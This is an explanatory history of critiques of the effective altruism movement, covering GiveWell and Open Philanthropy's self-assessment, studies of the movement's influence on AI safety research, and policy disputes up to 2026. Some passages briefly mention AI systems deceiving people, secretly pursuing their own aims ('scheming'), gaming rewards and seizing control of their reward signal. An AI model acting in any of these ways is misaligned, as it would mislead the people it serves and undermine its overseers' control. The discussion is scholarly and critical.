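One of the people behind the open letter on Intentional Insights defended Todd on the forum. He thought bad criticism usually did much more harm than bad praise, and that Constantin's treatment of Todd, which he considered unfair, was the best example. He also thought the movement was more honest than almost any other group he knew, because other people had challenged all of Constantin's examples at the time. However, ACE's page stayed up for more than a year after critics first challenged it.

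Hoffman agreed that "lying" was the wrong word but thought the double standard was a serious problem. In a court, each side can leave out the facts that hurt its case because the other side will present them. If critics have to meet a higher standard than supporters, which Hoffman called a tax on criticism, readers hear less from critics and have to rely on the organisations to volunteer the evidence against themselves. Todd had said that the organisations were often too busy to do this.

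MacAskill thought that showing the target a draft might be worth the extra burden on critics, because critics who do so make fewer mistakes and write less angrily, which makes the target more likely to listen. Nick Beckstead added that, in his experience, checking with the target first made criticism easier as well as better.

Hoffman used ACE to show what sharing a draft with the group it criticises could hide. If Constantin had sent ACE a draft, ACE might have added the warning and she might have dropped the example. Readers would then have trusted ACE more for seeming to correct itself unprompted, when it had ignored complaints for years.

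Raymond Arnold, writing as Raemon in *Building Cooperative Epistemology* (2017), roughly agreed with Constantin's main points but thought her essay lacked the cooperative spirit she was asking for. He wanted critics to expect criticism in return, so that people would not keep repeating bad arguments. In a comment to Hoffman, he suggested that critics could send a draft without waiting for an answer. He worried that foundations outside the movement that might have been considering becoming more open would see Todd called a liar and decide against it. Hoffman asked whether Todd should have emailed Vance before criticising her post. Arnold accepted that the rule did not fit Vance's case, since she was discussing whether to sign a pledge and hadn't accused anyone of misconduct.

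A commenter on Arnold's post said he had criticisms of the movement that he would probably never publish. He said that to avoid damaging his relationships, he would have to water them down or spend more time on the wording than it was worth. Another person replied that at least a dozen people were in the same position. Outsiders can't check this, but it is a better reason for concern than anything Todd wrote. Unjustified praise can also waste money by keeping a weak programme funded for years.

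### From money moved to a seat on a board

Hoffman made his own charge in April 2017, soon after Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI. Hoffman, in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, compared the movement to a three-year-old whose parents had given her a chart and promised stickers for good behaviour. One morning she covered the whole chart with stickers herself and expected them to be proud. He argued that the movement had done something similar in four steps:

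1. GiveWell predicted how much good a charity would do and checked that the charity did the work. But it measured its own success by visits to its website and by "money moved", the donations people made on its advice, and did not test whether its predictions came true.
2. It used the resulting reputation to start what became Open Philanthropy, which took on problems where results are harder to measure and donors have to rely more on its staff's judgement.
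3. Open Philanthropy then paid for a seat on OpenAI's board. A donor who picks charities claims to choose better than other donors, but one who buys influence over an organisation claims to know better than the people running it.
4. CEA encouraged ordinary donors to give through EA Funds, whose managers all worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. For a time Giving What We Can's website called the funds "the highest impact option for donors".

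Hoffman's best evidence for the first step was VillageReach, a charity that improved vaccine deliveries in Mozambique. GiveWell had estimated that VillageReach could save a life for $1,000, and directed more than $2 million to it before dropping it as a top charity in late 2011. GiveWell said publicly that VillageReach had limited room for more money. When Hoffman asked, GiveWell told him it had also found problems with the programme's expansion and reasons to doubt its own original conclusion. GiveWell still counted the donations as part of its impact. Hoffman thought it should count the money as a cost if it no longer believed in a recommendation.

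Hoffman called the general pattern a confidence game, in which someone gains people's trust and uses it to get them to invest more. In a Ponzi scheme such as Bernie Madoff's, the organiser pays old investors with new investors' money and calls it profit. In Hoffman's version, people invest credit for achievement rather than money. They trust an organisation because of what it promises, and the organisation then treats their trust as a record of success and asks for more.

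He didn't think such schemes were always bad. The US Social Security system pays today's pensioners out of today's taxes, and many people are glad it exists. He also offered a less loaded description, a venture that depends on ever more borrowed trust. He objected that a bad programme gains more than a good one from keeping its own accounts. He wanted organisations to take on narrower tasks, make a separate case for each and give more responsibility to outsiders, such as the development economist Chris Blattman.

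### Replies to Hoffman

Some readers of the forum copy of *Effective altruism is self-recommending* answered that GiveWell had earned its reputation by publishing its reasoning for anyone to inspect. On this view, a donor could see that GiveWell's staff chose charities more carefully than most people do, even without proof that their predictions were right. Hoffman agreed that this openness was a public service, but said that making an audit easy is different from carrying one out. One of these readers admitted that he had never thought to ask whether GiveWell had audited itself.

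Another dispute was about bed nets. GiveWell had stopped following data on malaria cases from the areas where the Against Malaria Foundation gave out nets, because the foundation thought the data too poor to show real trends. Hoffman complained that nobody was checking whether the nets worked. A commenter called this an unfair "gotcha". Malaria can rise or fall for many reasons, so a change in cases where nets were given out is weak evidence of whether they work. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and they had already shown that nets work.

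Hoffman replied that an effect large enough to appear in trials should usually appear when whole regions get nets, and that he had not seen anyone calculate whether the data were too noisy. The commenter was right that poor follow-up data shouldn't overturn good trials, but Hoffman was right to want more than an old trial result and proof that the nets were delivered. Conditions change after a trial ends. For example, mosquitoes can become resistant to the insecticide.

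The confidence-game comparison is weakest for Open Philanthropy. Nearly all its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who could question the staff directly and had spent only a small part of their fortune. As one reader pointed out, they did not have to rely on GiveWell's public image. The comparison fits EA Funds better, because CEA was asking for donations from people who had much less information. Vaughan answered for CEA that the funds' pages listed Beckstead's earlier grants and writings, so donors could judge him. Hoffman agreed that those pages were clear, but he worried about newcomers who had read an introduction mostly about poverty and careful measurement and were then invited to trust Beckstead's judgement about the far future.

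A reader of Open Philanthropy's blog asked why the organisation hadn't given the OpenAI seat to Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Stuart Russell. Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy had considered people outside its staff, but that he would not explain the choice in detail. He added that he was consulting AI safety experts heavily and that there were often good arguments for deferring to them. This partly answers the complaint that he was relying on his own judgement, but outsiders still had to take his word about the consultation.

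### What counts as a result in AI safety?

Hoffman took AI risk seriously. He thought improving the far future mattered more than anything people could do for the present, and that Open Philanthropy had funded the most serious-looking safety programmes. But he didn't think anyone had a good plan for working on the problem directly, and he wanted outsiders to wait for results before trusting Open Philanthropy with more.

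Donors to AI safety might never find out whether their money helped. GiveWell could discover that VillageReach's expansion was going badly, but a donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe learns very little when none happens. Suppose a research programme, if it works, will cut the chance of an AI catastrophe this century from 10% to 9%. The chance of a safe century is then 91% if the programme works and 90% if it is useless. Someone who began 50% confident that the programme works should, after a safe century, raise that confidence only to 0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.90), or 50.3%.

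Funders therefore need substitutes, and Open Philanthropy used several. One was outside review, but its grants to MIRI show that this can be a weak check. Open Philanthropy made a grant in 2016 despite mostly unfavourable reviews, and gave much more the next year partly because of one favourable review.

Research output, such as the papers from the Future of Life Institute's first grants, is easier to count. But researchers can publish papers on "safety" that don't make AI safer, so someone has to judge the work. Dewey did this for Open Philanthropy, but he had helped run the grant competition, so his review was not independent.

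Forecasts come closest to what Hoffman wanted, because they can turn out wrong. One of his critics cited Open Philanthropy's numerical predictions about its grants, such as the one for Russell's centre at Berkeley, as a reason to trust the organisation. People can use such predictions to judge whether a funder understands its grantees, but not whether the grantees are reducing the risk. The predictions are also useful only if someone later scores them and publishes the results, and it is not encouraging that the review of the OpenAI partnership apparently went unpublished.

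Much of the other evidence, such as the growth of the field and Coefficient Giving's survey of influences, is similar to "money moved" as a measure. It would look just as good even if the new researchers were working on the wrong problems.

People who gave their time faced the same difficulty. A commenter on Hoffman's essay had recruited for MIRI's secret research programme between 2017 and 2020. He could barely judge whether the research made sense, because MIRI wouldn't tell him the details and he lacked the technical knowledge to assess them anyway. He relied on his admiration for Yudkowsky's philosophical writing. He didn't regret the work, but wished he had been more aware of how completely he was deferring to someone else.

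Funders have better options now that capable AI systems exist. Apollo Research and others can test whether a model deceives people, so a donor can find out whether a safety method changes how the model behaves. A method that works on today's models might still fail on a much more capable one, but testing can reveal failures before anyone relies on the method.

### The charges after FTX

By 2022 some members thought Constantin's essay no longer applied. In August a reader of *EA has a lying problem*, a link post on the movement's forum, called it extremely out of date and told others not to waste their time on it. FTX collapsed three months later. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to the movement, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

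After the FTX fraud, Constantin's warning about people who deceive others to raise money for the greater good looked much more serious. But her essay did not predict the fraud. Its examples were about a pledge and some leaflets, and would not have led anyone to suspect a cryptocurrency exchange. One donor's fraud also doesn't show that leaders who knew nothing about it were dishonest.

Hoffman's essay can seem more prophetic than it was because he used Madoff's fraud to explain his argument. He was writing about credit for good works, and an audit of charitable grants would not have uncovered FTX's missing customer deposits. His point about borrowed trust does apply to FTX, though. Bankman-Fried's gifts made the movement look successful, and his place in the movement made him look trustworthy, but neither showed what FTX was doing with its customers' money.

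GiveWell has since acknowledged some weaknesses in how it checked its work. Its public list of mistakes now includes its failure from 2014 to 2016 to make hiring an economist a priority. MacAskill had suggested in 2012 that GiveWell pay two leading development economists to review its recommendations, and it stopped commissioning outside reviews the following year.

Late comments on Hoffman's essay, at least one written after October 2023, credit him with "calling it early", but they refer to the movement's shift towards recommending itself and don't mention FTX. One commenter agreed that outsiders should wait for results before giving an organisation more responsibility, but added that some organisations' results will just be more analysis, an exception that would have covered much of AI safety in 2017.

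## Interviews, document studies and citation studies of the movement's influence on AI safety

Hoffman wanted outsiders to check what the effective altruism movement had achieved. From 2023 several researchers studied it, but most asked how it had shaped AI safety rather than whether its grants had worked. They read the movement's documents, interviewed people in the field and counted who wrote papers with whom. They found a close-knit community with many ties to effective altruism. Showing that the movement caused the field's habits is much harder, because no AI safety field developed without it and could serve as a comparison.

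### Did talk of poverty recruit people for AI?

*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) argued that the movement used phrases like "doing good" for two different projects. Its public material was about giving to well-tested charities for the poor, while its leaders and its most involved members cared more about AI, existential risk and the other interests of transhumanists such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Gleiberman described a funnel in which newcomers arrived because of the charities and some went on to adopt the other project.

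Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, watched the movement's online discussions for four years without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 public documents and based her paper on 4,836 of them, including 1,197 from LessWrong, Felicifia and the movement's own forum. She used archived websites to recover deleted pages and see how organisations had changed their wording, and she traced money between the organisations. She interviewed nobody, because CEA advised members to consult it before giving interviews and she expected people to be franker with each other online than with her.

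According to her detailed history, Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004, and Bostrom helped make Giving What We Can's first logo. In 2010 and 2011 Beckstead talked to the media about ending poverty while he was writing about existential risk, and an extract from his thesis won a 2011 FHI writing contest. The most direct evidence for a funnel is a 2012 remark by MacAskill, who wrote approvingly that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animals, then heard the arguments about existential risk and were often convinced.

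All this shows that journalists were wrong to call the interest in AI a recent turn, but it is weaker evidence of a recruitment strategy. MacAskill was describing what happened to people, and the same thing would happen without one if poverty were easier to explain to newcomers. Gleiberman found documents by searching and following links, and she favoured posts by leaders and posts about outreach. She therefore can't say how much of the movement's public material left AI out, or how many recruits changed causes.

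The best reply to Gleiberman is that the movement hid very little. Muehlhauser listed existential risk among its four focus areas in 2013, and Gleiberman herself describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". She quotes Todd and MacAskill complaining in public that people wrongly thought effective altruism was only about poverty. From late 2017 the reading list on the movement's main website left out global poverty, which a movement using poverty as bait would have featured.

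Karnofsky is also a problem for her account. He controlled far more money than anyone in Oxford did, and he published a long critique of MIRI in 2012, the year she gives for the movement's formal launch. If there was a plan from the beginning, he was not part of it. *Buying Good*, an essay on the movement's forum, offers the simpler explanation that the movement drifted, because it left "good" and "effective" so open that members could justify almost any cause.

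If there was a funnel, it also worked unevenly. In the 2018 members' survey, people who had joined through Giving What We Can were less likely than others to put AI first. Gleiberman accuses the movement of a lack of candour, though she says she has no doubt that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good. Her charge probably fits some of the movement's publicity, but not the change of mind that brought in most of the money.

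### Gebru and Torres on the movement's ancestry

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace AI safety to a wider group of ideas they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists all hoped that technology would take people far beyond their present limits. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres connect the whole group to eugenics, the attempt to improve the inherited traits of the human population.

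Torres explained the argument in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Torres said that profit fully explains what an oil company does, but half or less of what AI companies do. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had a long history in these circles before they co-founded DeepMind. They picked up the idea there that superintelligent machines would bring either utopia or, by default, destruction, and Torres said they started the company because of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and the field of AI safety came from the same circles. Torres thinks that without these ideologies we would almost certainly not be talking about human-level AI today.

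Torres belonged to this community for ten years and worked on AI safety, so the account draws on experience as well as documents. Some of it is well established, such as MIRI's close ties to transhumanism. But nobody can test the claim that people would not otherwise be discussing human-level AI, and the fear of losing control of machines is older than effective altruism. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they became more capable.

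*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes two further replies from critics of the TESCREAL account. The critics say that the account lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who first worried about it believed.

The second reply is stronger, because a person's background can explain why they took up a question when few others did, but it doesn't show whether their answer is right. The field's ancestry is more useful for judging what it may have overlooked. People who expect a great future in space may think less about who loses their job or benefits this year because of a bad algorithm.

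### One epistemic community

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and colleagues argued in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing and judging knowledge. Their paper appeared in the same journal issue as Gebru and Torres's.

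Ahmed told Hendrix that she had noticed these people as a graduate student at Berkeley, when they were tightly clustered and well placed but not mainstream. She began the study in 2022 because she thought Bankman-Fried's money might make them mainstream. Some computer science professors had used grants from his fund to get out of a semester's teaching, and thought of the money as just another grant.

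The team studied four "sites" of the community's culture, which Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, listed when Ahmed gave a talk there. Most of these practices began before 2015 or grew during the next few years:

- **Forums and career advice.** LessWrong and Felicifia are older than the movement's name, and 80,000 Hours began in 2011. AI has been at or near the top of 80,000 Hours' list of problems since 2016.
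- **Forecasting.** Bostrom helped to survey experts about the timing of advanced AI before 2015. In 2016 Karnofsky made a forecast part of his case for spending on AI safety.
- **Research papers.** *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with turning philosophers' worries into a technical agenda of five problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward. Four of its six authors (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano) were advisers to Open Philanthropy.
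- **Prize competitions.** FHI's writing contest in 2011 is an early example. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition was far larger, but it paid for planned research and did not reward finished work.

Between 2015 and 2018 the community gained a technical literature and much more money. It already had forums and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues say these practices reinforce each other. They begin with an imagined student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads papers on the forums about making those models safer. At each step she gets advice from people who already share the same outlook.

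Coefficient Giving's survey of influences suggests that many careers began this way. But almost any research field has shared values, favourite outlets and older members who advise younger ones. Ahmed and colleagues would have needed to compare AI safety with another field to show that it is unusual, but they chose not to study parallel communities in depth. Some of the people Ahmed met fit the description only loosely. They wore the movement's merchandise but told her they didn't agree with all its ideas and just liked the community.

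The journal issue's review process is also a small weakness. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, said the contributors reviewed each other's papers. Reviewers elsewhere had earlier told several contributors to be less negative or generalise less, which Burrell and Metcalf took as pressure not to criticise the powerful. The editors may have been right, but friendly review among people who share a point of view is one of the habits critics dislike in AI safety.

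### What 17 safety experts thought had gone wrong

Some of the same complaints come from inside the field. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. FAR AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, published the results. These were the main answers:

| Mistake | People who named it |
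|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Deferring too much to a few leaders | 4 |
| Being too close to those companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting public opinion and policy | 3 |

The numbers are minimums because McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone, so the other eight people did not necessarily approve of abstract arguments. He chose interviewees for their seniority and variety, and partly for how easily he could reach them. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Several people criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. McLean asked about the AI safety community, not effective altruism, so the answers apply to the movement only to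 the extent that the two overlap.

The nine critics of abstract argument mostly had Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writings in mind. Alex Turner objected to Bostrom's warning that an AI trained by reinforcement learning would try to maximise its reward and so seize control of the reward signal. Turner said that some systems might do this, but that the training method doesn't make it inevitable. Jamie Bernardi said that early writers had imagined an agent reasoning its way to general intelligence from first principles, while the abilities of recent models came mainly from huge amounts of data. That criticism has become slightly weaker since 2024, because companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and sell models that work as agents.

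Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's early research by saying that there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best work available. That is a fair defence of doing some theory in 2016, but not of doing almost only theory. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out an agenda that year that suited the machine learning of the time, and Open Philanthropy's advisers already doubted that MIRI's approach would help with deep learning.

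The eight who called the field insular had different complaints, and some had more than one. Two wanted more contact with universities, where stricter review might improve the work. Two thought computer scientists and mathematicians undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, for instance, said they treated "human values" as a fixed list, while social scientists see norms as something people keep producing through their behaviour. Two disliked the jargon. Ajeya Cotra thought groups such as MIRI were too secretive. Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists preferred to work with people who thought as they did.

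Two of the eight complained that AI safety had dismissed AI ethics. Adam Gleave, FAR AI's founder, said that both fields want independent audits and more testing, and that stopping a language model from producing toxic text is a good exercise in controlling it.

### AI safety and AI ethics

AI ethics researchers study harms such as biased automated decisions, mistreatment of workers and damage to the environment. Their dispute with AI safety researchers became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Ethics researchers objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms that AI companies were already causing.

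Bristow and colleagues list the complaints that AI ethics and AI safety researchers make about each other. Ethics researchers see safety researchers as a uniform, wealthy group that takes money and attention from people suffering now. Safety researchers say their critics dismiss the danger without good arguments and call it hype or religion. Bristow and colleagues describe these two camps as stereotypes and found much agreement between real researchers, for example on the need for regulation.

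They also describe differences that could have divided the fields even without effective altruism. Safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build machines nobody can control, while ethics researchers think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future, so the two groups would naturally spend their time differently. AI ethics grew out of studies of algorithmic bias and the sociology of science, so its researchers trained in different departments from safety researchers and learned different standards of evidence.

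The movement may have widened the gap between safety and ethics researchers, though. It favours helping the greatest number of people, including future people, whereas ethics researchers tend to put the worst-off first. It also gave safety researchers their own funders, conferences and forums, so they had less need to win over anyone else.

The boundary between AI safety and AI ethics is itself disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition, under which a project is AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Nearly all AI ethics would then be AI safety, and the divide would be within one field. They find that safety researchers and organisations often talk in ways that don't fit this definition. Counts of papers on each side depend partly on where the person counting draws the line.

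### Counting co-authors and references

Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics by looking at who publishes together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper and author by the share of keyword matches that were about safety, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

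By the study's measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, either safety or ethics. The camps were also further apart than chance would predict. Of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, 16.9% were connected through shared co-authors within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the "safety" and "ethics" labels were shuffled at random.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the fields, but their evidence for this is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration would be expected in any network with a few very prolific authors. In addition, 51% of the 4,564 authors had keyword matches for both subjects, which suggests that the fields were not very separate, although a single stray keyword could put someone in this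 mixed group.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the two main ethics conferences, both of which began in 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 labs and researchers. A language model scored almost every paper from 1 to 4 for how seriously the paper dealt with the other field and how far it combined the two.

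They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged". Three-quarters of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics. Open hostility was rare. About 26 ethics papers rejected the safety field's whole approach, and about six safety papers rejected the ethics field's. Another 59 papers, from both fields, seriously tried to connect the two. The fields engaged with each other most often on the question of whose values an AI system should follow.

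The 95.4% sounds worse than it is, because a low score can't reveal a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, which is how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement. A paper on how noisy data affects a robot would count as disengaged just for sticking to its subject. It's also hard to know whether 95.4% is high without the same figure for two other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics. The scores are uncertain too. When the pair checked 272 papers by hand, they at first agreed with the scores only moderately. Agreement improved after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own answers.

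Neither study can attribute the divide to effective altruism. Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020, five years after Open Philanthropy's first AI grant, so they have no earlier period to compare. They say the movement has heavily influenced AI safety, but they base this on the history of ideas, not on their network. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave institutions and incentives to sociologists and anthropologists who can do fieldwork. Ahmed and her Princeton colleagues have begun something like this with a second study, on how alignment researchers work.

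A better test would follow researchers before and after their first grant from a funder tied to the movement, and compare them with similar researchers who never received one. If the money causes the separation, the funded researchers should gradually stop writing papers with ethics researchers.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data study posted on LessWrong, reports that grants and research rarely coincided, which suggests that funders didn't simply control research topics. Funding for governance ran ahead of publications, while interpretability attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. But much interpretability research was done inside companies such as Anthropic, whose salaries don't appear in grant records. People from the movement could have shaped that work by doing it themselves.

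### Was a separate community worth its costs?

The harms of insularity are easiest to see in how the field checks its own work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who live with, date and work with each other in a few cities and publish much of their work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Even people who work on alignment professionally must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore existing papers and reinvent known methods.

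Groupthink is another danger. Critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, compare it to studies of ape language about 50 years ago, when researchers who badly wanted to find language in apes saw more of it than was there. Most of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected AI to be dangerous. The critics want stricter evidence because they take the risk seriously.

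Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it was criticising its own backer's field. It also presents the case for the field's separation from academia. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and machine learning researchers of all kinds now post papers online before anyone has reviewed them.

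Universities were more open than this suggests. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition drew far more applicants than it could fund, and most of the winners worked at universities. Some may have relabelled existing work, but Russell's centre at Berkeley shows that a leading academic would build a whole programme if someone paid for it. Universities mainly lacked money and a few respected people willing to go first. The movement helped to supply both, and it could do so without confining the research to a small group.

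Separation was easier to justify for the earliest work and for strategy. When MIRI began in 2000, there was no university department for it to join, and a researcher who needed colleagues' approval might have dropped the subject. As late as 2017, Dewey could find no academic field that trained people for strategy work. Separation was harder to justify for mathematics and machine learning, where outsiders could judge the work. The academics who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy were mostly unimpressed, and a closed group tends to miss that kind of criticism.

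Nobody has measured whether the field's isolation made its research worse. Outside reviewers could test this by grading forum posts and conference papers on the same topics without knowing where each came from. The original excuse for isolation has weakened. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. A young researcher can now work on AI safety with a supervisor and a funder who have nothing to do with effective altruism, which was close to impossible in 2014.

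## Claims that the movement steers AI policy, or that AI companies steer the movement

Scholars have mostly studied the movement's influence on research, while politicians and journalists care more about its influence on governments and companies. Some of these critics say wealthy donors use effective altruists to steer American AI policy and frighten the public. Others make nearly the opposite accusation, that the movement has become too close to AI companies to restrain them. Both groups point to ties from 2015 to 2018, such as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, but most of the events they complain about came later.

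### Policy fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), who summarised the investigation for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" and that the fellows were directly shaping AI policy.

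The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit then about a year old, ran the fellowship. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, Horizon trains people with technical expertise, mostly in AI and biotechnology, then helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, the Defense Department and think tanks such as RAND. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

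Open Philanthropy publishes a database of its grants, which makes "covertly" a strong word. The placements are good evidence that people it supported had access to policymakers, but much weaker evidence that any senator or agency did something different as a result.

Export controls on advanced computer chips show why it is hard to tell who influences policy. Effective altruists tend to support the controls, but so do national security hawks, who want to keep the chips from China's military. A fellow who recommends them to a hawkish senator may therefore have no effect on policy. Altman has disputed the idea that American firms are short of high-end chips, so fellows who support the controls are not clearly serving OpenAI's interests.

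*Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a post on the movement's forum, says the investigation hinted at two different problems. Fellows might be lenient toward big AI companies because of Open Philanthropy's ties to them, or they might care about long-term risks that didn't matter yet. These suspicions are compatible if talk of distant dangers distracts Congress from regulating today's products, but they conflict if people who fear those dangers want the strictest rules.

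### The Trump administration's attacks

The Trump administration turned against the movement in September 2026, after Altman, Dario Amodei and other industry leaders had warned publicly about the dangers of AI. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), in Fortune, reported that Emil Michael, a department under secretary, had called the movement's ideology dangerous. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

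Scribner (2026) reported in the Axios article *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the officials think the movement's worries about safety would make the United States fall behind China. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, argued that groups linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

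The officials are right that Open Philanthropy has long funded AI safety and once funded OpenAI, and that many effective altruists work at the leading AI companies. They infer from this that the demand for regulation comes from one small ideology. But some of the warnings that preceded the attacks came from Altman, who has had little reason to do what the movement wants since directors with ties to it voted to remove him in 2023.

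The usual reply is that far more people worry about AI than have ever belonged to the movement. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. That would be roughly 170 million adults. The largest of the movement's surveys between 2014 and 2018 found about 2,600 members worldwide. People in both parties share the concern, according to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Forlini thought hostility to AI had, if anything, grown since the administration began its campaign.

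These numbers don't show where the concern came from. A small group could have started a worry that millions of people now share, for example by funding the research and experts that journalists rely on. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and its ideas reached many people who have never heard of effective altruism.

However, for most of its history the field did not behave as if it planned to frighten the public. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI safety organisations long preferred to talk privately to researchers, executives and policymakers, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, moved decisively towards public outreach only recently. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most.

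The public's main worries about AI also differ from the movement's. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group, while job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked fairly high. This does not contradict Politico's result, because someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still worry more about losing their job. But the poll makes it hard to credit or blame the movement for most of the public's anger. It also means that AI safety groups can't assume that everyone who dislikes AI supports them.

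The movement's opponents also have money for politics. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. The lower figure is about 26 times Horizon's first grant, though Horizon is only one of the groups on the other side.

Effective altruists also have critics on the left. A former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees them as only slightly to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". Many of those critics suspect the movement of serving the AI industry.

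### Old allies turn against Anthropic

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, went public on 19 November 2026. The day before, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers object that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, yet races to achieve it first. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it.

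The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit under the researcher Dan Hendrycks, led the statement. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center wrote that it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the Center had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatures. The Center should have been clearer about its role from the start, since it was accusing a company of misleading branding.

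The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers rarely agree about AI. They include Émile Torres, who regards effective altruism as a dangerous cult, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. So distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond people who want AI development to stop, but the signers probably have incompatible ideas of what the company should do instead.

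Several signers go back to the AI safety field of 2015 to 2018:

- Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute ran the 2015 grant competition.
- Thomas Dietterich won one of its grants.
- Nate Soares works for MIRI, which Open Philanthropy funded in 2016 and 2017.
- Mark Nitzberg is executive director of the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy helped Stuart Russell to launch.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who had defended the movement against Srinivasan, signed as well.

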